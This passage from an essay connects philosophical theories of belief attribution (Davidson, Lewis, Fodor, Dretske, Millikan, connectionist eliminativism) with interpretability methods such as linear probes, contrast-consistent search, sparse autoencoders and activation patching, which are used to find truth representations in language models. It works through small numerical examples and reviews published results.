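In *Belief, Rationality and Psychophysical Laws*, Jackman tests Davidson's argument with an imaginary brain scanner, the cerebroscope. Its users scan many people and find that everyone in a certain brain state, @, believes that rhubarb is nourishing. Then the scanner detects @ in someone who could not reasonably hold this belief.

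On Davidson's view, the users should withhold the belief and keep the reading of @, so the correlation fails. Jackman compares this correlation to the one between shape and function in chess. Every small wooden tower we have seen may be a rook, but a piece is a rook because of how it moves, and players could use the towers as knights.

How convincing this is depends on how unreasonable the belief would be. Suppose @ occurs in a woman who thinks that no plant with poisonous leaves is nourishing. She knows that rhubarb has poisonous leaves but has never connected the two. She eats rhubarb when she feels weak and recommends it to her friends. Her beliefs conflict, as many people's do, and the users should trust the scanner. Now suppose @ occurs in a man who sincerely says that rhubarb is worthless as food. He leaves it on his plate when he is starving and never reasons as if it were nourishing.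 The users have good reason to think that, in him, @ is not the belief that rhubarb is nourishing.

Jackman builds a dilemma from this difference. On a robust understanding, rationality requires complete consistency and belief in every consequence of what one believes. Nobody is that rational, so we have no duty to revise our attributions to make people meet the standard. On a minimal understanding, rationality requires only the inferences that every mind is disposed to make. We would have to reject an attribution that violated this standard, but a physical system could satisfy it. The philosopher Brian Loar proposed fifteen logical constraints of this kind, including that a person who believes "not (*p* or *q*)" believes neither *p* nor *q*. In a brain, the state assigned to the first belief would never occur together with the state assigned to *p* or the state assigned to *q*. A scanner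 that identified states by their roles in such a pattern would never report beliefs that broke the constraints.

Jackman concludes that no single standard does everything Davidson needs. This seems right about consistency, but Loar's constraints leave something out. If we swapped "rhubarb" and "spinach" in every belief the scanner reports, the logical relations would stay the same. The scanner would need something more to connect the states with the plants, just as the interpreter of "Ann runs" needed something to connect "Ann" with Ann rather than with her shadow.

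Davidson could also deny that minimal rationality is a fixed list of rules. We can make sense of an odd lapse or two, but a hundred may leave us with no idea what the person thinks. If no list captures this judgement, nobody can build it into a scanner. But Davidson didn't prove that no such list exists, and he later agreed with the philosopher J. J. C. Smart that opponents might find his argument circular.

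The scanner's users learned what @ indicates by interpreting people, so at first they have no reason to trust the scanner over a good interpretation, but that could change as its record grows. People must once have checked thermometers against what felt hot or cold, but a doctor now trusts the thermometer when a feverish patient says he is freezing. After a million successful readings, a conflict between the scanner and an interpretation might be good evidence that the interpreter has missed something, such as the man's reason for hiding his opinion of rhubarb.

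### Are useful correlations still possible?

Davidson accepted that brain science could tell us a great deal about thought. *Representation and Interpretation* mentions the effects of many chemicals on alertness and attention, and it predicts more precise explanations as brain science advances. His argument concerns how far we can refine such generalisations. We can improve a rule about falling objects by adding physical conditions, such as air resistance. "The burned child avoids the flame" is also a reliable rule, but he thought we could remove all its exceptions only if we stopped talking about what the child fears or remembers. A scanner that identified beliefs correctly ninety-nine times in a hundred would therefore be consistent with his argument.

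Suppes, who had conducted experiments on decisions with Davidson, doubts that physics differs from psychology in this way. Quantum mechanics gives only probabilities, and physicists often study systems that they can't isolate from their surroundings. Suppes adds that psychologists have derived precise statistical laws too. One concerns children learning a simple mathematical concept, such as that of an isosceles triangle. On each trial, a child who hasn't learned the concept answers correctly with probability *p*, and then has a probability *c* of learning it. A child who has learned it always answers correctly. To give a wrong answer on trial *n*, a child must have failed to learn on all *n* − 1 earlier trials and then guess wrongly. The probability of a correct answer is therefore

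P(*n*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)ⁿ⁻¹.

If *p* is 1/2 and *c* is 1/4, the probability rises from 50 per cent on the first trial to 62.5 per cent on the second and about 72 per cent on the third. Nobody observes the moment of learning, but the model predicts the pattern of mistakes, including when the last one is likely to occur.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks precise laws can't involve the mind, but a weaker one to Davidson's claim about mind and brain, because the formula predicts answers and doesn't describe neurons. The experimenters also decided in advance which concept a correct answer would show. Jerry Fodor defended psychology differently, arguing that the laws of every science except basic physics hold only when other things are equal. Davidson agreed that geology and meteorology are often less exact than the study of perception, and claimed only that psychology's inexactness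 comes from the norms of interpretation and so can never be removed. But geologists make good predictions without strict laws, and a researcher who wants to know what someone believes may not need strict laws either.

### Lewis starts from the physical facts

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines an interpreter who knows all the physical facts about a man named Karl, including the masses and charges of his particles, his physical history, and what his body would have done in other circumstances. She has to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis used her to dramatise the question of how the physical facts determine the mental ones, not to propose a practical method. Davidson agreed that two people can't differ mentally without some physical difference, but he doubted that physics could state what everyone with a given belief has in common. Lewis thought it could,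 if we understand the language of physics broadly enough.

Lewis proposed six constraints on a correct interpretation:

- **Charity:** Karl believes roughly what we would have believed with his evidence and training, and his basic values are roughly like ours.
- **Rationalisation:** His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for his behaviour.
- **Truthfulness:** He and the people he talks to generally try to say what is true in their language, and expect this of each other.
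- **Generativity:** A finite and reasonably simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences.
- **Manifestation:** His beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say.
- **Triangle:** He has the same beliefs and desires whether we express them in his language or in ours.

Lewis thought Davidson relied too much on what speakers say. His own preferred method begins with charity and rationalisation. The interpreter uses Karl's life history and all his movements to find his beliefs and desires, treating his speech as just more behaviour. She works out what his words mean only after that. The first step doesn't require Karl to have a language, so she could also apply it to the dog under the oak, though it might not tell her how the dog thinks of the tree.

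Lewis accepted some indeterminacy. The meanings of whole sentences may not settle what their parts refer to, and several interpretations may be equally good compromises between the constraints. But he denied that two seriously different sets of beliefs could both fit the constraints perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he wrote, this would show only that we had not yet found all the constraints. He called this a "credo", and it is more an expression of confidence than an argument.

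The six constraints cover Karl's evidence, actions and speech, but not his neurons. Lewis gives the brain a larger role in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), where he says we should interpret Karl's whole kind. He compares Karl with a Texas Instruments 58C calculator. In calculators of this model, a certain hardware state stores the number 6099241494 in register 17. One calculator has a defect that stops the state from playing its usual role, but we would still say that this calculator has the number in that register, because of what the state does in other calculators of the model. Lewis thought we could identify people's beliefs with physical states in the same way.

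This reverses the earlier conclusion about the man who lets his rhubarb go cold. If @ plays the role of the rhubarb belief in nearly everyone else, then he has the belief too, although nothing he does or says fits it. Such cases must be rare, since an interpretation that failed often would not be the best one for the kind. A drawback of this view is that what a man believes depends partly on other people's brains. Lewis also admitted that human brains might differ so much that no other actual person belonged to Karl's kind. People would then share no @, and the scanner's users would first have to interpret each person separately.

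### An inner language

Fodor expected to find more structure inside the head. On his theory, someone who believes that a cat is in the oak has an inner sentence with that meaning, stored the way beliefs are. If she hopes that a cat is in the oak, she has the same sentence in a different role. Her brain responds only to the forms of these sentences, as a computer does. The brain can still reason well, because a rule that turns "*P* and *Q*" into "*P*" gives a true conclusion whenever its premise is true, whatever *P* and *Q* mean.

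Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that thinking in inner words explains why any person who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. We should expect this if both thoughts are built from the same inner words, but it would be a coincidence if each thought were an unstructured whole. The theory also explains Lois's confusion, since she could have two inner names for one man. The argument is weaker for animals, because a map can also show the cat to the left of the tree or the tree to the left of the cat.

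If Fodor was right, someone who knew all the workings of a brain could discover its inner sentences. But Davidson objected that the form of a sentence doesn't reveal its meaning, and Fodor accepted this. He could not say that inner words get their meanings from English, since he thought that children have an inner language before they learn a public one, and that animals have one without ever learning a public one. So he needed to explain what makes an inner word mean "horse" without relying on anyone's thoughts about horses.

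### Horse, or cow on a dark night?

A natural proposal is that an inner word means whatever it reliably indicates. Fred Dretske developed this idea in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). On his account, a state carries the information that something is a horse only if the state and the background conditions together make it certain that the thing is a horse.

Suppose that a woman's inner word H occurs whenever she sees a horse. On a dark night she sees a cow, and H occurs again. She seems to have mistaken the cow for a horse. But cows on dark nights also reliably produce H, so H seems to indicate "horse or cow on a dark night". On that reading she has made no mistake, because the animal in front of her fits the description. We could explain away every apparent error by adding its cause to the meaning of H, and do the same for her other inner words, and then none of her beliefs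 could be false. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, since a disjunction is a statement joined by "or".

Dretske answered that H gets its meaning while she is learning. Her teacher shows her horses in good light and corrects her mistakes until only horses produce H. If a cow later produces H, she is wrong. Fodor objected that a cow seen on a dark night during the lessons would also have produced H. In that case, H never carried the information that a horse was present, and it was only luck that the teacher's examples were all horses. It is also hard to say when learning ends.

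Fodor's own solution was that mistakes depend on correct uses, and correct uses don't depend on mistakes. H means "horse" if:

1. horses cause H;
2. cows on dark nights would not cause H if horses did not;
3. horses would still cause H if cows on dark nights did not.

The woman confuses the cow with a horse because horses already produce H in her. If she learned to recognise cows in the dark, horses would still produce it. On Fodor's account, H therefore means "horse" rather than "cow", which is right. But horses also produce H through their appearance. If things that look like horses didn't cause H, then seeing a horse wouldn't either, so perhaps H means "thing that looks like a horse". Fodor replied that horses can cause H in many other ways, such as by neighing or leaving hoofprints, and that these don't all depend on a single appearance. Critics also ask why cows' producing H depends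 on horses' producing it, and not the reverse. Fodor can't answer that she uses H for horses and is trying to apply it correctly, because that assumes the meaning he set out to explain.

In teleological theories, which Ruth Millikan and others developed in the 1980s, what a state represents depends on its function. Hearts exist today because past hearts pumped blood, so pumping blood is a heart's function even when it fails to do so. Similarly, H may exist because it helped the woman or her ancestors deal with horses. If so, H is an error when the cow causes it, no matter what else reliably causes it. This explains error more directly than the other theories do, without requiring anyone to have intended anything.

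It is hard to say exactly what a state was selected for. A frog snaps its tongue at flies, and also at small dark pellets that an experimenter moves past it. Millikan looked at what made the frog's response successful in the past, and concluded that its state means something like "food". Karen Neander looked at what the frog's visual system is designed to detect, and concluded that the state is about something small, dark and moving. Fodor thought that facts about natural selection could not settle which was right, because the small dark moving things in the frog's pond were nearly always flies, so frogs that caught one caught the other. The same problem arises for a network trained on photographs. If every picture of a horse also contained a fence, training would have favoured a state that tracked either the horse or the fence.

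These theories also disagree with Lewis about how much the meaning of mental states depends on history. The copy of Davidson that lightning made from a log would have no ancestors and no past learning, so its states would mean nothing on a teleological theory or on Davidson's own view. For Fodor, the copy's inner words could mean what ours do, because their meaning depends on what would cause them, whatever their actual history.

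Interpreters can answer the disjunction problem by looking at what the woman says and does. She walks up to the animal, says "Oh, it's only a cow", and puts away her saddle. If she had believed that it was either a horse or a cow on a dark night, she would have had nothing to take back and no reason to bring a saddle. Lewis could add that "horse" is a more natural category than "horse or cow on a dark night", just as he preferred Ann to her shadow. But the theories of inner content were supposed to show how a state could have a definite meaning whether or not anyone interpreted it, and they all leave several candidate meanings.

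### What if beliefs have no separate states?

So far we have assumed that a brain or network contains a state for each belief. Ramsey, Stich and Garon questioned this in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). They argued that our everyday explanations of people require beliefs to be separate states that have meanings and can have effects independently. In one of their examples, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying. We ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which one did, even if Clouseau held both all along.

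They then trained a small neural network to judge sixteen sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Cats have gills", as true or false. It had sixteen input units, four units in a middle layer and one output unit. Each connection had a weight, a number that determined how strongly one unit affected another, and the same weights contributed to its answers about every sentence. No part of the network stored "Dogs have fur" alone. When they trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs", its weights differed throughout from those of the first. Both networks had learned that dogs have fur, but they shared no obvious physical feature that corresponded to it. They concluded that if human memory works this way, there are no beliefs as we ordinarily understand them.

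Stich emphasised in a later exchange with the philosopher Andy Clark that the conclusion is conditional, since only certain sorts of network are incompatible with the ordinary conception of belief. Clark and others pointed out that the weights are the wrong place to look for beliefs. A network that mixes everything together in its weights may still produce distinct patterns of activation, and similar inputs may produce similar patterns. Ramsey and his co-authors had anticipated this objection, arguing that a pattern of activation disappears when the network moves on to another sentence, whereas Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed even while he is asleep. That is a good reason not to identify a lasting belief with a passing activation. But the pattern could still be what happens when the network *uses* the belief, and Clouseau's case is about the use of beliefs.

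Egan questions the other premise in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*. On its minimal account of what we commit ourselves to when we say that someone believes something, ordinary talk of belief includes no theory of how the brain stores information, so a discovery about storage could not show that nobody believes anything. This suits interpretationists, who take beliefs to belong to the whole person. But Davidson couldn't accept it without qualification. He held that the woman at the light switch acted for a reason only if that reason caused her to act, so he too needs a difference between the reason that moved her and one she merely had.

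A network with four units in its middle layer is also weak evidence about a brain or a large language model. Researchers can investigate whether a larger network stores its beliefs separately. They could try to change its answers about fish eggs, in every setting where the subject comes up, without changing its answers about dogs.

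## How are states found in a neural network without asking it?

Lewis's interpreter knew all the physical facts about Karl and had to work out what he believed. Nobody knows all those facts about a person, but researchers come close with language models. They can record every activation, repeat a run exactly, and change one number while leaving the rest alone. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) says he thinks AI researchers need a way to interpret a system's inner workings in terms of beliefs, goals and other propositional attitudes, and he counts Lewis's project as a version of this.

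Chalmers expects a neural network to encode lasting attitudes in its weights and currently active ones in its activations. The four main methods for finding such states all work on activations, so at best they find currently active beliefs.

### Linear probes

A linear probe tests whether activations differ in a regular way between, for example, true and false sentences. A researcher collects sentences that she can label as true or false. She runs each one through the model and records the activation at one layer, usually for the last token, because only that activation can reflect the whole sentence. A program then uses the activations and labels to find a list of weights, w, and a single number, b, for the formula

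p = sigmoid(w·h + b).

To get w·h, we multiply each number in the activation h by the matching weight in w and add the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number x into one between 0 and 1. The program leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only w and b until p is close to 1 for the true sentences and close to 0 for the false ones.

An activation in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose that w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, and that "Paris is in France" produces the activation (1.2, 0.4). Then

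p = sigmoid(2 × 1.2 − 1 × 0.4 − 0.5) = sigmoid(1.5) ≈ 0.82.

If "Paris is not in France" produces (0.1, 0.9), the same probe gives

p = sigmoid(2 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.9 − 0.5) = sigmoid(−1.2) ≈ 0.23.

The output for each new sentence is p, and researchers read a value above 0.5 as "true". They call w a truth direction because moving any activation along w raises p.

The method assumes that if a network represents truth, it does so along a straight line, or direction. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call the general idea the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong form, directions are the best way to represent every concept, and in its weak form, this is true of only some concepts. They regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation, because linear probes succeed with many concepts but researchers have also found nonlinear representations. A linear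 probe could miss representations of that kind.

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell used more flexible probes, small neural networks with several layers, to classify the activations of a language model. They trained each probe on some topics and tested it on a topic it had not seen, with fairly good results. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with LLaMA 30b, another of Meta's models, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). Their probes, trained on topics such as animals, cities and inventions, correctly classified 81 to 83 per cent of sentences about science.

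Levinstein and Herrmann then tested the same probes on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, worse than the 50 or so expected from guessing. Scores this low suggest that the probes had learned something systematic, perhaps a feature that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. Adding the original science sentences and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated science sentences only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

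More varied training might have produced a better probe. But Levinstein and Herrmann argued that a researcher can train only on sentences whose truth she already knows, and that other properties may coincide with truth across all of them. The probe might detect whether a sentence is true and commonly believed, true and easy to check online, or accepted by scientists. As with the horse pictures that all contained a fence, the researcher can't tell from training alone which property the probe has learned.

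### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find out what a model knows without using truth labels, so that the method could work even when people can't check the answer. They used the fact that if a statement is true, its negation is false.

Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, starts with a set of yes-or-no questions and no answers. Each question becomes a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers record the model's activation for each text. One obvious difference within every pair is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, they subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations, and do the same for "No". Then they train a linear probe to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average,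 across the pairs:

(p(s) − (1 − p(not-s)))² + min(p(s), p(not-s))².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises it by 0.25 for doing so. With the two probabilities from the Paris example, the total is

(0.82 − 0.77)² + 0.23² ≈ 0.003 + 0.053 ≈ 0.06.

To answer a question, CCS averages p(s) and 1 − p(not-s), which here gives about 0.8, or "yes". But the formula doesn't fix which end of the scale means "true", because a probe that gives 0 to every true text and 1 to every false one also gets the best possible score, zero. Burns and colleagues used whichever reading made more answers correct, so the accuracy they reported for a set of questions could not fall below 50 per cent.

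They tested six models on ten sets of questions. Excluding one model that had already trained on most of these sets, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for probes trained with labels. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations did not fall. The researchers had hoped for this result, but it depends largely on UnifiedQA, because most of the other models were not misled.

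CCS assumes that few features other than truth satisfy the consistency test. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy it. Take the property of mentioning an animal. Let k be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the others. Suppose a probe gives k to the "Yes" text and 1 − k to the "No" text. The quantity that CCS minimises is then

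(k − (1 − (1 − k)))² + min(k, 1 − k)² = 0.

The probe passes perfectly, whatever the correct answers are. The proof shows only that such probes can exist, and training might still tend to find the one that tracks truth.

Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS training finds. They gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The CCS probes then classified the reviews no better than chance, and many instead separated the "Banana" prompts perfectly from the "Shed" prompts. In a more realistic version, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes learned her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. With a model trained to follow instructions, Alice had to repeat her opinion more forcefully to produce an equally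 clear result.

Plots of Chinchilla's activations still showed positive and negative reviews in partly separate groups, but the groups for the added words were further apart, and CCS had picked up that more prominent difference. Levinstein and Herrmann found a similar problem in LLaMA 30b, where their CCS probes scored between 50 and 57 per cent. In the model's last layer, the probes averaged 0.97 on plain sentences and 0.04 on negated ones, so they had mostly learned to detect the word "not". Subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent this. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that even if subtraction removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, the next most prominent one need not be truth.

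Like Loar's constraints on beliefs, the consistency test rules out some interpretations of an inner state but leaves many others. The experiment with Alice also raises the problem of roles again, because a consistent set of judgements that a probe finds inside a model may belong to a character in the text. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods without labels to have trouble distinguishing a character's judgements from the model's own.

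### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activations into many features without anyone choosing them beforehand, whereas a researcher who trains a truth probe has decided in advance to look for truth. A network's individual units are often hard to interpret because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping directions. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis for large language models.

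The input is a large collection of activations from one place in the network, produced by ordinary text without labels. One part of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns each activation h into a much longer list, z, which contains a strength for each feature. The decoder, D, gives every feature a fixed direction. It multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds up the results to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

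‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the original. The second adds up the strengths, weighted by λ. To keep the total low, the autoencoder has to describe each activation with only a few features.

Suppose an autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation (0.6, 0.8) exactly by using the first direction at strength 0.6 and the second at strength 0.8, for a total strength of 1.4. It can also rebuild it exactly by using the third direction alone at strength 1. Training favours using the third direction alone because the total strength is lower.

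The method lists the features active for each piece of text. These features have no names at first, so a person or another language model looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and describes what they have in common. Researchers therefore still need words at this stage. By mid-2024, researchers had extracted millions of features this way, many of them much easier to interpret than single units. The method assumes that activations are sums of a few meaningful directions.

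The preference for few features can also mislead researchers. Suppose that the first feature in the example, (1, 0), stands for words that begin with "s", and the third, (0.6, 0.8), stands for the word "short". When the network processes "short", the third feature can rebuild the activation on its own, so the first remains inactive. A researcher relying on the first feature would wrongly conclude that the network had not registered the word's first letter. Barez and colleagues call this feature absorption, and suggest detecting it by comparing the feature with a linear probe for the same concept.

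Even a correct list of features may not tell us what a network believes. Chalmers notes that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". A feature might correspond to a whole statement, but nothing in the training requires it to.

### Can a probe find what the network never uses?

A successful probe shows that a property can be worked out from a network's activations, but not that the network uses it. A forester can find a tree's age by counting its rings, though nothing in the tree depends on the count. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that, in networks trained on artificial tasks, probes could detect a property well above chance even when it was random noise unrelated to the task. Networks with less capacity were less likely to carry such irrelevant information, which suggests that a network with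 spare capacity passes on much of its input.

A probe may also succeed because it has learned the task itself, not because the network represents the answer. A sufficiently flexible probe can learn almost any task from activations that merely identify the words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a check for this while studying whether ELMo, an early language model, represented parts of speech. Its control task gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random, and the word kept that label wherever it appeared. ELMo could not have represented these invented labels, so a probe could learn them only by memorising which label went with which word.

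They then subtracted a probe's accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real one and called the difference selectivity:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more flexible probe was 0.1 points more accurate on parts of speech, but it learned the random labels almost as well, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6 per cent) than on the first, but its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. Accuracy may have been higher on the first layer because that layer made individual words easier to recognise.

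*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the design of Hewitt and Liang's control. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control always gives it the same random label, so it rewards memorising alone and does not resemble a real language task. The criticism is fair, but researchers can design other controls for whatever shortcut they suspect. To test a truth probe, for example, they could give each city a random label, so that every sentence about Paris is labelled "true" and every sentence about Athens "false". If the probe learned these labels as easily as the real ones, it might just be recognising cities.

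*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe might succeed just by detecting how early a state came. To check this, the researchers shuffled the real labels among states from the same position and trained control probes on them. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, all 50 real probes outperformed their controls.

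A control task can show that a probe relies on more than memorisation or a shortcut, but it can't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews experiments in which researchers removed information from a network's activations. Removing information that probes could read very accurately sometimes made little difference to the network's performance. To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change its activations.

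### Causal interventions

In a causal intervention, a researcher runs a network on a text, changes the activation at a chosen layer and token, lets the computation continue, and measures how the output changes. She treats the output as an effect of the intervention rather than as a report on the network's internal states, much as a doctor taps a patient's knee and watches the leg.

Activation patching is a kind of intervention that copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model must answer "true" or "false" to "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy". The researcher records an activation while the model processes the first sentence and inserts it at the same place while the model processes the second. If the answer changes from "false" to "true", the copied activation carried something that affects the answer. But it may have carried information about the word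 "France" as well as about truth.

She can be more precise by copying only the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction. This part is

(w·h / ‖w‖²) w,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, which is 2² + (−1)² = 5 in the earlier example. For "Paris is in France", w·h is 2, so the part along w is 0.4w, or (0.8, −0.4). For the negation, w·h is −0.7, and the part along w is (−0.28, 0.14). Taking this second part out of (0.1, 0.9) and putting the first in its place gives (1.18, 0.36). The probe's reading for the negation rises from 0.23 to 0.82, while everything at right angles to w remains the same.

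In steering, the researcher adds a chosen amount of a direction to the network's internal state. Adding half of w to (0.1, 0.9) gives (1.1, 0.4), and the probe's reading rises to 0.79. That rise follows from the probe's formula, so it is not evidence about the network. The researcher still has to test whether the network now treats the sentence as true. Answering "true" more often is weak evidence, because the direction may only favour the word "true". It would be better evidence if the network also answered "yes" when asked whether Paris is outside France, and planned a journey accordingly.

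Researchers can also remove a direction. Subtracting the part along w turns (1.2, 0.4) into (0.4, 0.8), and (0.1, 0.9) into (0.38, 0.76). The probe now gives 0.38 for both, so it no longer distinguishes them. Yanai Elazar and colleagues called this amnesic probing in 2021 and measured how the removal affected a model's performance. A large drop suggests that the model was using the information. But Barez and colleagues warn that the absence of a drop doesn't show that the model wasn't using it, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the answer in another way.

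All these methods assume that the change affects the property of interest and little else. Removing a direction can damage other concepts that overlap with it, and a large push may put the network into a state that no ordinary text would produce. Researchers also test sparse autoencoder features by turning a feature off to see whether its concept disappears from the responses, turning it on to see whether the concept appears, and checking that other concepts stay the same. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) also treats interventions as the way to find out whether a network uses what a probe has found. These tests don't settle what else a pattern needs to count as a belief.

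### How well do truth probes work now?

By 2025, researchers were studying how well truth probes work on new material. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questioned whether all language models represent truth along a direction, but reported that probes generalised well. The probes did better when sentences changed only in simple logical ways than on general question-answering tests. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) investigated why, and suspected that the number of steps needed to judge a statement was part of the reason.

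They trained linear probes on four models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b. Some statements could be judged from one fact, such as "The city of Paris is in France." Others added a negation, joined two facts, or were about how many cities in a list were in a certain country. They also used sums with one, two or three operations. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that always gets the order wrong scores 0.

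In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes for simple facts were almost perfect from the fourth layer on. But from the fourth to the tenth layer, the same probes scored close to 0 on negated statements, because they used a direction that reversed whenever the sentence contained "not". By the middle layers, probes trained on plain statements also worked on negated ones and on pairs of facts.

This may explain some of the earlier failures, but probably not the one Levinstein and Herrmann reported, because they probed the last few layers of LLaMA 30b. Their probes were also more flexible and their topics more varied. So a researcher can't avoid the problem just by probing later layers.

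The most impressive result was that, at layer 25, a probe trained only on sums with one operation scored 0.96 on factual statements about cities. True sums and true statements about cities share no obvious superficial feature that false ones lack, so this is some evidence that the model represents correctness independently of the subject.

The probes did much worse when the model had to keep track of intermediate results. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82 on other lists of that length, so the activations did contain information about which statements were true, but the first probe missed much of it. Similarly, probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Poulis and colleagues did not compare these results with the models' own answers. A model that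 has read a long sum once may not have computed whether it is correct, which would leave little for any probe to find.

Putting a question such as "Is the following correct?" before a statement also changed the truth direction. For simple facts, the directions with and without the question were almost at right angles in some layers, and probes trained on plain statements lost much of their accuracy there when the question was added. Different wordings of the question produced very similar directions. Adding a question also helped when the topic changed, raising the score of the probe trained on simple sums from 0.96 to 1.0 on statements about cities. The model seems to process a statement differently when told to judge it, so a probe should be trained and used under the same conditions.

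According to Poulis and colleagues, Junteng Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that probes trained on one task did not carry over to others, but that training on more than 40 datasets helped. In 2025, Stefan Schouten and colleagues showed that adding a premise before a statement can change how a probe classifies that statement. This might be a fault, or it might be desirable, since a person who learns something new may also change her mind.

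Poulis and colleagues studied four models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for much larger models or for models trained to reason at length. They also probed only the last token. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* reports that information about truth tends to concentrate in the tokens that state the answer, so a probe at the end of a text may miss some of it.

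### How far can researchers rely on sparse autoencoders?

Researchers have published autoencoders for Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Llama-3.1-8B, and have trained others on OpenAI's GPT-4. Barez and colleagues describe several remaining problems. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, between 10 and 50 per cent of the features rarely activate. New designs rebuild activations more accurately, but this does not reliably make the autoencoders more useful for other tasks.

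The most serious problem in looking for beliefs this way is that the features can depend on chance. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. Common features with a clear meaning tend to appear in both, while rare ones vary widely. When many directions overlap, several short lists of features can describe the same activation equally well, just as two lists described (0.6, 0.8) exactly. Barez and colleagues therefore advise treating an autoencoder's features as one approximate description of the activations, not as the network's true parts.

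A related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, learns features that can replace part of the network's computation instead of only describing its activations. In one test, when researchers fully replaced that part of an 18-layer model with the learned features, the altered model chose the same most likely next token as the original for only about half of the prompts.

For a concept that researchers can name in advance, such as truth, Barez and colleagues recommend probes or other methods that use labels. Autoencoders are more useful for discovering features that nobody thought to look for. Some researchers now train a language model together with its autoencoder, so that the feature directions overlap less and each activation breaks down into features in only one way. This makes the features easier to recover, but it also changes the model, so the features they find may not have been in the original.

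## When does an internal pattern count as a belief?

A smoke alarm has an internal state that tracks smoke and sets off a siren, but few people would say the alarm believes there is a fire. A pattern in a language model could likewise track truth and affect the output without being a belief. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein had found that truth probes failed on negated sentences, and they wanted to work out what such probes should detect. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), they propose four requirements for a belief-like pattern: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

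Decision theorists can measure people's beliefs without looking inside them, for example by paying for accurate forecasts. Suppose a forecaster announces that rain has probability x. She receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it stays dry. If she really gives rain a probability of p, she expects to receive

p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)(1 − x²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (x − p)².

She controls only x, and the last term is zero when x = p, so she does best by being honest. But nobody can pay a language model, and it is unclear whether a model would care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that an interpreter could not work out models' beliefs from their behaviour, because models did too little besides produce text. Since researchers can see and change everything inside a model, the two philosophers proposed looking there for a mechanism that marks sentences as true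 or false and helps determine the output.

### The four requirements

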